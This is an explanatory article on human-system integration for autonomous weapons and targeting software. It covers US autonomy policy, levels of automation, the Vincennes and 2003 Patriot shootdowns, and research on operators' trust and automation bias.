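# Human-system integration for autonomous weapons and critical decision-support systems

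## What does it mean for a person to control a machine that selects targets or advises on them?

Human-system integration (HSI) is the engineering practice of designing equipment, staffing, training and procedures together to fit what people can do. In military work, it covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, and software that finds or recommends targets for a person to accept or reject. Both are in wide use. Air defences that can fire without waiting for an operator have existed since at least the 1980s. Targeting software is newer, but by March 2026 the American armed forces were using one such platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

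A person usually has some formal authority over what these machines do. How much that person can change depends on what the machine has already done by the time they have to decide, and on the time, information and training they have.

### The parts of human-system integration

The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* gives the official American definition of the field, which has seven domains. Human factors engineering is the design of displays, controls and tasks. Manpower is the number of people a system needs, and personnel is the aptitudes and experience those people must have. The remaining domains are training, safety and occupational health, force protection and survivability, and habitability, which means living and working conditions. Under this definition, the domains are interdependent, and the work includes making trade-offs among them.

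Small attack drones in Ukraine show how the trade-offs arise. In *Defining Autonomy* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people involved in striking one target with one drone. Each drone has its own pilot, someone else monitors the sensors and signs of electronic warfare, an engineer readies the payload, and a commander decides whether to strike. An army that wants more drones without more soldiers has to automate some of those jobs. If one person then watches several drones, each drone needs fewer people, but the display has to change, the job may suit a different sort of recruit, and training has to include practice in noticing when the automation fails.

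Most engineering projects used to focus on the technology and rely on training to deal with the human side, according to *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work on systems engineering. This led to equipment that was hard to use and maintain, high staffing costs and a greater risk of catastrophic loss. The US Army was among the first to try to fix these problems, with its 1986 Manpower and Personnel Integration programme (MANPRINT).

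### One engagement, from detection to assessment

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target. A missile-defence battery, such as the American Patriot, has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and a set of launchers. It handles a single incoming object in six steps.

In the first step, detection, the radar receives echoes and a computer joins successive echoes into a track, meaning a moving object with a position, speed and heading. The crew can decide where the radar looks, but nobody could assemble tracks by hand at this speed. The computer then identifies the track by comparing its behaviour, and any reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query, with stored criteria, and labels it as a missile, a hostile aircraft or a friendly one. The crew can do more at this step, because they can check the label against flight plans or call another unit, and can change it.

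Selection means choosing a track to shoot at. The computer can rank tracks by threat and match each to a launcher, and an operator can reorder or remove its choices. At the decision step, a person or the computer commits to firing. During the engagement, the interceptor flies to the target, and the crew can abort some weapons in flight but not others. Assessment is the last step, and it covers whether the interceptor destroyed the target and whether the battery should fire again.

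The crew exerts much of its influence before the first of the six steps. Commanders decide what the battery defends and the rules under which it may fire, and the crew sets the operating mode. When an engagement lasts only seconds, these earlier choices may be most of the control people have.

The history of air defense explains why so much of the engagement sequence now runs inside a computer. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, recounts that early gun crews threw up a "curtain of steel" and fired at whatever threatened them. That changed in the 1950s with long-range bombers and expensive missiles, because someone had to choose the best-placed unit to fire one or two missiles at each attacker. Later command systems computed recommendations for that choice. Patriot, fielded in the early 1980s, put the decision logic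 into the weapon itself. In both wars against Iraq, it engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored. It also fired on friendly forces after misclassifying tracks, particularly in the 2003 war. The paper describes the operator's job as having changed from working the system against one threat at a time to supervising a pool of resources.

A targeting cell is the staff group that chooses and vets targets for air or artillery strikes. It goes through the same six steps over hours or days. Suppose software sifts drone video and intercepted signals and finds what looks like a rocket launcher under trees. It passes the location to the cell as a nomination, a proposed target for people to review. Analysts look at the evidence, check what else is nearby and consider who might be hurt. A commander approves or refuses. A separate unit carries out the strike, and analysts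 later study the damage. Mistakes during review can do serious harm. FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (2016) describes a Pentagon manual, which warns that careless target development can do strategic harm to the United States and its allies, in addition to any civilians it kills.

Unlike the battery, the cell has time and several people to examine the evidence. But the battery's crew is usually looking at objects in the sky that are plainly moving towards something, while the cell has to work out from fragments of information whether a vehicle is a military object at all.

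### Weapons that select and software that advises

In 2012 the United States became the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is usually called Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered another update by early September 2026, so the 2023 wording may change.

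The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". This category includes operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A "specific target group" means a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, not a type of tank. An operator who sends a weapon against the tank column on a certain road is therefore using it semi-autonomously, but one who sends it to look for any tank of a certain model lets the machine select the target.

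Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether it selects its own targets, and has little to do with how sophisticated it is. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone several decades old. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles for up to nine hours, waits for radar emissions that match a stored library, then homes in on the source and attacks. It is an autonomous weapon even though it needs no machine learning to do this. A missile that flies to a target its operator chose is not an autonomous weapon, even if it is much more sophisticated than the Harpy.

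The semi-autonomous category is broader than its name suggests. Such a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise those selected, time the shot and guide itself to the target in the final phase, provided that the operator keeps the decision to select. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or group "for engagement", so software may identify a truck as a launcher, but a person must choose it as a target to attack. The weapon still fits the definition if that person just takes the top item from a ranked list, because the definition sets no minimum for what the operator must know or how long the operator must look. A separate clause, however, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

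The missile-defence battery can switch between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, its operator approves each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew intervenes, which makes it operator-supervised. Under the directive, a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous for approval purposes, whichever mode the crew is using.

The targeting cell's software falls outside all of these categories as long as it only advises. It is then a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. The directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so software can influence every strike in a campaign without meeting any of the tests that apply to a single loitering drone.

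Bondar and Mande of CSIS think this is a mistake. They argue that the decision to kill is increasingly made in the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs the drones, and that the definition should cover any such "agent", whether or not it is inside a munition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definitions to rewriting them. The CSIS proposal is persuasive where software sends orders to weapons with no person in between, a step that Bondar and Mande expect soon. It would change less for the targeting cell than it seems to, because their definition still requires that the system act without further human intervention. If even one officer had to approve target nominations, the definition would not cover the cell's software.

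### Stages and levels of automation

Legal categories distinguish machines by who selects the target, but engineers have needed finer distinctions because automation comes in degrees. Hawley and colleagues reproduce Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4, it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that action if the operator approves. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7, the computer acts and then reports to the operator, and at level 10 it ignores the operator.

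One number for a whole system conceals a lot, though. A machine may gather and interpret all the evidence while leaving the final choice to a person, or a person may make the choice unaided and leave the execution to a machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree:

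- *Acquiring information.* At a low level the machine points a sensor. Higher up it highlights some of the data, and higher still it filters, so that the operator sees only what passed the filter.
- *Analysing it.* The machine may extend a track into the future, or combine many readings into one label or score.
- *Choosing.* This covers the range from listing options to settling on one, and Sheridan's scale fits it best.
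- *Acting.* The machine carries out the choice, as when an interceptor launches and steers itself.

They argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They therefore proposed judging a design first by its effects on the person: workload, loss of skill, complacency, and situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next). The design would then be judged by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

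Applied to the two examples, the scheme looks like this.

| Stage | Battery, semi-automatic mode | Battery, automatic mode | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar and computer form the tracks | Radar and computer form the tracks | Software filters video and signals; analysts can ask for more |
| Analysing it | Computer labels each track; crew can relabel | Computer labels each track; crew can relabel if time allows | Software matches objects to target types; analysts check |
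| Choosing | Computer proposes a shot; operator approves | Computer chooses; crew can veto | Software ranks nominations; commander approves or refuses |
| Acting | Computer launches and guides the interceptor | Computer launches and guides the interceptor | A separate unit carries out the strike |

The main change in automatic mode is in the third row, where the computer takes over the choice, though the crew may also have too little time to relabel a track. Sheridan called this *trading* control, because one party hands a function to the other. When person and computer handle different parts of the task at the same time, as in the targeting cell, they are *sharing* control. Automatic mode is nominally level 6, but if the missile arrives before anyone can judge the track, the veto is useless and the battery is working at level 7.

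Some human factors researchers have criticized the scheme. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what happens in real settings. This is a serious objection to using the four stages to forecast performance, but it matters less if they are used to list who has done what before the weapon fires.

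### What "in the loop" leaves open

A person is *in* the loop when the machine needs approval for each action, and *on* the loop when the machine acts unless the person stops it. Both phrases are common in public debate, but even officers misunderstand the rules about them. Allen of CSIS quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who believed in 2021 that American policy obliged him to keep a human in the decision cycle. The policy did not oblige him to do so, and the 2023 revision did not change that.

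A larger problem is that the phrases describe only the third stage, choosing. An officer who decides to strike a building after watching it for a week counts as "in the loop". So does a reviewer who receives a map reference, a cropped image, the label "launcher" and a button marked "approve". In the reviewer's case, software has already selected the footage, identified the object and prioritized it over others.

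An invented example shows what approval can and cannot correct. Suppose software scans 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them rocket launchers. It finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. The cell then receives 18 real launchers and about 20 other vehicles, so slightly more than half of its nominations are wrong, even though the software's error rates look small. A careful reviewer who rejects four in five of the false nominations and keeps all the real ones cuts the wrong targets from about 20 to about 4. This large reduction is the strongest argument for keeping a person at this point.

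The gain depends on the reviewer having something the software lacked, such as another sensor, knowledge of the district, or more time to look. A reviewer who sees only the cropped image and the label has little basis for disagreeing with them, and operators sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. No reviewer can recover the two launchers that the software missed, because they never appear on the list. Someone would have to search the footage that the software passed over, and the cell's designers have to decide whether to staff that search long before a nomination arrives.

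## What went wrong when crews supervised automated air defences?

In July 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner. In March and April 2003 American Patriot units shot down two friendly jets. People had the authority to hold fire in all three cases. The cruiser's crew misreported data from working equipment, whereas the Patriot crews acted on false threat reports from their equipment.

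### Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the Airbus, killing about 290 people.

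The official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks and many of the operators' button presses. The tapes could not show what the captain and two of his senior officers did at their consoles.

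Much of the confusion concerned the codes an aircraft's transponder sends in reply to a friend-or-foe query. Only military aircraft use Mode II, but both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. The table compares the recorded data with the crew's reports. Times are in GMT and distances are in nautical miles. Some times in the last column are estimates.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
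|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 miles, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | Identification supervisor announces a Mode II code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Air-warfare officer tells headquarters that an Iranian F-14 is approaching; another officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
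| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | An operator says that it is losing height |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Tactical information coordinator starts repeated range reports, and soon reports a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at missile launch | Several operators later recall about 7,800 feet |

The F-14 report probably began with a query sent to the wrong place. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His friend-or-foe indicator picked up replies from a particular area, which he had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. The area stayed near the airport while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply that he saw. American intelligence had linked the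 reply's code, 1100, with Iranian F-14s.

Aegis never attached that reply to the airliner's track, because the indicator worked partly independently of the main system. When the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again, he got only a Mode III reply. By then the F-14 report had gone out over the ship's internal voice circuits, and an operator had put the F-14 label on the large screen in front of the captain.

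The false report of a descent is harder to explain, because the coordinator's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have swapped the altitude and range figures, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Navy medical specialists offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already expect. The figure of 7,800 feet was the wreckage's actual altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

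The captain had little chance to catch either mistake. He was watching the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the consoles. The large screen could not show altitude in real time. He first learned of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. When the aircraft was 20 miles away he held his fire, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He relied on his air-warfare officer for the air picture, and that officer could have read the altitude from his own console. The officer told the investigators that he had reacted to colleagues he knew to be reliable, not to the data.

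Some of the other evidence against the airliner was weak. The pilot did not answer the ship's radio warnings, but was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the international distress channel, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The flight had also left 27 minutes late, which may have made it harder to match with the timetable in the control room.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that correct information would have changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that the crew assumed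 to be hostile, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

Crowe is more convincing about the label than about the altitude. Fogarty's team itself listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, although he based that judgement partly on whether its course would bring it near his own ship.

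### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. They give the case as an example of how algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice from a machine, can cause harm. Their source is *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), which Lauren Kahn wrote with Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

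The US Department of Defense investigation does not support that claim. Crowe wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" it tracked, and that this still required human judgment. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. An operator assigned the first label, "unknown-assumed enemy".

Aegis had accurate data consistent with an airliner: a Mode III code, a steady climb, and a course inside a commercial air corridor 20 miles wide. But a person had to decide what the aircraft was, and the data were not conclusive, because Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III codes and sometimes followed commercial routes.

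With this correction, the case looks more like a breakdown in communication under stress than distrust of algorithms. Aegis gave the crew no identification to reject, and they accepted one electronic reading, the stray Mode II reply, too readily. But officers overrode the recorded altitude by acting on spoken reports that contradicted the numbers on their consoles.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

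At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query, received no reply and fired. The pilot and navigator died.

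The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. Patriot classified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friend-or-foe reply. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

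Both the aircraft and the battery had identification problems. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, would have prevented the classification. The battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board believed the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

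The crew had about one minute to decide and little information to check Patriot's label against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had completed their training, but it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little coverage of false alarms. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

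US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that its investigators found that the transponder's failure had led to the misidentification and that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British explanation is more useful, because transponders sometimes fail and an air defence has to cope when they do. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but pilots could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

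The second shootdown followed an attempt to prevent another accident, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of the 2003 accidents. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode, to give people a second look before anything fired.

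Radar interference then produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the units to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no missile, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the strike killed its pilot.

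An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and may not have known they were shooting at an aircraft. The standby procedure gave the director a decision to make, but it worked only if he remembered that in automatic mode "ready" also meant "fire".

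### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. The board also identified three shortfalls behind the accidents. Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's software, displays and largely automatic procedures were better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, which outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

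Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's design. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit by mistake. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on that mode, but after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War the Army shortened training and used less experienced crews. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

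Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on software development. He attributes the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented it. Hawley also criticises how the Pentagon buys software, because most serious evaluation comes when a design is nearly complete. Ding's argument explains the Tornado's misclassification well, since no crew could have rewritten the classification criteria in a minute. It explains the decision to fire less well, because training and better communications could have led the same crew to question the classification.

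### Army and Navy practice

CSET compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, which can perform much the same functions, including automatic fire. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode, and taught them that parts of the system were prone to fail. CSET describes the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human.

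They also point out that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and that an operator confirmed engaging a misidentified track. This fits the British account of the Tornado, in which the crew launched the missile. Requiring an operator's approval was not enough when the operator had learned to trust the system's label.

Crews would not always do better by trusting machines less. More doubt about the anti-radiation label might well have saved the Tornado from the Patriot, but on the Vincennes the air-warfare officer needed to believe his console over his colleagues. Doubt about equipment also may not stop a crew from firing. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by CSET, warns sailors that friend-or-foe equipment may be faulty, but tells them that if time is short and they get no correct reply, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that advice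 could still have fired on a Tornado with a dead transponder.

The inquiries' more specific recommendations are more useful. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screen and making the friend-or-foe query follow the selected aircraft. The British board's findings imply a need for narrower classification criteria and a working link to headquarters. After 2003 the Army added oversight of Patriot's firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software. He also warns against supervising too closely, because operators who insist on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack.

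The crews faced different situations, so the difference between the services cannot by itself explain the accidents. The Vincennes was in a gun battle beside a busy civil air route, while the Patriot units were waiting for ballistic missiles among thousands of friendly flights. Each crew might have made the other's mistake in the other's situation.

### How often such errors occur

Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on what one counts. By Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board noted that the some 60 Patriot units deployed may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many opportunities, even a very rare failure would eventually kill someone.

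Both percentages are correct, but the first describes the risk that a Patriot shot will hit a friendly aircraft, and the second describes the risk to each friendly flight. Neither is a reliable forecast. With two errors in 11 engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying error rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. That interval assumes that the engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions, but commanders changed the procedure between the two accidents.

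Even less data is available for the Vincennes. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The US Department of Defense investigation does not report how often a crew mistook an airliner for a fighter and then corrected itself. Hawley mentions close calls with Patriot in the 1991 war, but only as anecdotes. Estimating how often crews make these mistakes would require records of the tracks they judged correctly, including those that nobody fired at.

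## When do operators trust a machine too much or too little?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the system's wrong label, while the air-warfare officer on the Vincennes believed his colleagues even though his own console showed the right altitude. Both needed what human factors researchers call calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the machine is at that moment. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in laboratories.

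### What calibrated trust requires

Lee and See's influential 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, covers research on trust between people as well as trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and it can lead people to rely on the machine when they should not. Distrust is trust that falls short of them, and it can lead people to reject help they should have taken.

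Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Lee and See also use the term resolution for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator has poor resolution if they think a label is "fairly reliable" whether it is right 70 or 99 per cent of the time. Trust should also be specific. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts each function or mode according to its own record. With high temporal specificity, an operator's trust rises and falls with capability as conditions change.

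Patriot crews needed both kinds of specificity in their trust. An operator who judged the whole system by its success against ballistic missiles in 2003 would have put too much trust in its classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The later shootdown of the F/A-18 began with radar interference, so that crew needed to trust the tracks less while the interference lasted.

Operators in a targeting cell have to judge several software functions separately, because the software's ranking depends on its object recognition, which depends on its video filtering. In *Trusting machine intelligence*, Mayer (2023) describes military trust as building up in similar layers, from sensor data to autonomous systems to decision support. He argues that the risks of poorly calibrated trust increase in the same order.

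According to Lee and See, people base their trust on what the machine has done (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). Patriot crews had seen few real engagements, so they had little performance to judge by. To learn that the system's criteria could also fit a friendly jet, they needed to know the rules by which it classified a track (its process), because knowing that its purpose was to shoot down missiles would not have warned them.

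### How trust rises and falls

Trust takes time to catch up with a change in reliability. When Lee and Moray introduced faults into a simulated industrial plant, operators' trust fell over a period and then recovered over another. A first-order differential equation described the pattern. The simplest equation of that type is

dT/dt = (P − T)/τ

where T is the operator's current trust, P is the level of trust that the machine's present performance would eventually produce, and τ is a time constant. If τ were ten trials, an operator would have closed about 63 per cent of the gap ten trials after a sudden failure. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation.

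In the experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, because operators could learn to work around the constant one. Early failures had a lasting effect on trust, even after reliability improved. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a study using a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision warning, found that people trusted the system less when its errors were more recent. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60 to 90 per cent, and Lee and See conclude that no single threshold exists.

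Operators can judge each function separately when they can see its results. In the plant experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But an operator who stops using a controller can no longer see how well it performs, which may be why trust did not fully recover after the faults ended. Conversely, operators check a trusted machine less often, so they may miss its occasional faults and come to trust it more.

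Analysts in a targeting cell can keep comparing the software's nominations with the raw video even if they don't accept any, but they learn from this only if someone eventually establishes what each object was. Missile-defence crews have even less to learn from because real engagements are so rare, and most operators' trust has to come from training, exercises and reputation.

### Trust in surveys and reliance in behaviour

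Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people do with the machine's output. The two measures often don't match. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average, so people who say they trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

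Lee and See explain how trust in a machine can differ from reliance on it. Trust is an attitude that contributes to an intention to rely on the machine, along with workload, perceived risk, the effort of using the machine and the person's confidence in their own ability. But the person may not have time to act on that intention. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, adds to these factors the machine's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and earlier experience with the machine.

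Self-confidence can distort reliance even when the machine is no worse than the person. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Liu, Fuld and Wickens gave people automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

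Personality questionnaires are no better as a guide. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general complacency about automation and then had them monitor a system whose reliability stayed constant. Those who scored as more complacent detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while the others detected only 18.7 per cent. An army could not safely use such a questionnaire to decide who should supervise a weapon.

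Behaviour gives stronger evidence, but only if the researcher knows when the machine was right. In a common design, people give an answer, see the machine's advice and then give a final answer. Accepting wrong advice is an error of commission, one of the two kinds of automation bias. The other is an error of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. An experiment can detect omission errors only if it includes cases where the machine gives no warning. Rejecting correct advice may be a sign of algorithm aversion, but the person may also be confident in their first answer.

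### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment of this design with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

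Each respondent did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Depending on the difficulty, respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and some features in the picture were partly or entirely hidden.

In most rounds, a supposed team member then offered an identification. Respondents were told that this adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, and respondents could keep or change their answer after seeing it. In the control rounds, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

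Respondents changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, describing it as extensively tested raised this rate by only about 1.7 percentage points, while a harder round raised it by about 3.5. Extensively tested human analysts were the most persuasive advisers, but respondents preferred an algorithm still in training to a human analyst still in training. People with little general trust in AI paid little attention to how well tested the algorithm was.

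The best-known result concerns AI background, Horowitz and Kahn's index from 0 to 1 of a person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Their model predicted that people with the lowest scores would switch answers 20 per cent of the time after an algorithm's advice. The predicted rate rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. On their account, complete novices avoid AI, beginners rely on it too much, and people who know more rely on it about the right amount.

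The evidence for the last part of that curve is thin. The highest score anyone achieved was 0.86. At that score, the model's published coefficients imply a switching rate of about 19 per cent, almost the same as for novices. The 16 per cent figure is for a perfect score, which nobody had. Only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

A high switching rate also doesn't by itself show automation bias, because it includes people who corrected a mistake after good advice. Horowitz and Kahn separately analysed respondents who had done poorly during practice and then switched after an algorithm's advice. About half of the switches by those with little AI background were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This suggests that AI background helped people judge when to take the advice, at least if they were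 weak at the task.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a small amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets who took part with 702 people from the nine-country sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

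The cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often. This holds for both sets of figures Kahn and colleagues report, which are 14 and 23 per cent of rounds in their summary tables, and 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in their comparison of conditions.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer, and only when an algorithm gave advice. This left 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, which the researchers sorted as follows.

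| | Changed answer to match the advice | Kept first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | *Automation bias:* public 143 (9.0%), cadets 20 (3.9%) | *Correct rejection* |
| Right advice | *Correct use* | *Algorithm aversion:* public 718 (45.1%), cadets 229 (44.4%) |

The remaining 731 trials for the public and 267 for the cadets were correct rejections or correct uses. The difference in automation bias was statistically significant, but the difference in aversion was not.

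The percentages for automation bias look low because they are calculated over all trials, including those with correct advice, where that error was impossible. About half the advice was wrong, so counting only the trials with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates. Kahn and colleagues did this in a regression that also adjusted for practice scores, beliefs about AI, AI background, age and sex. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

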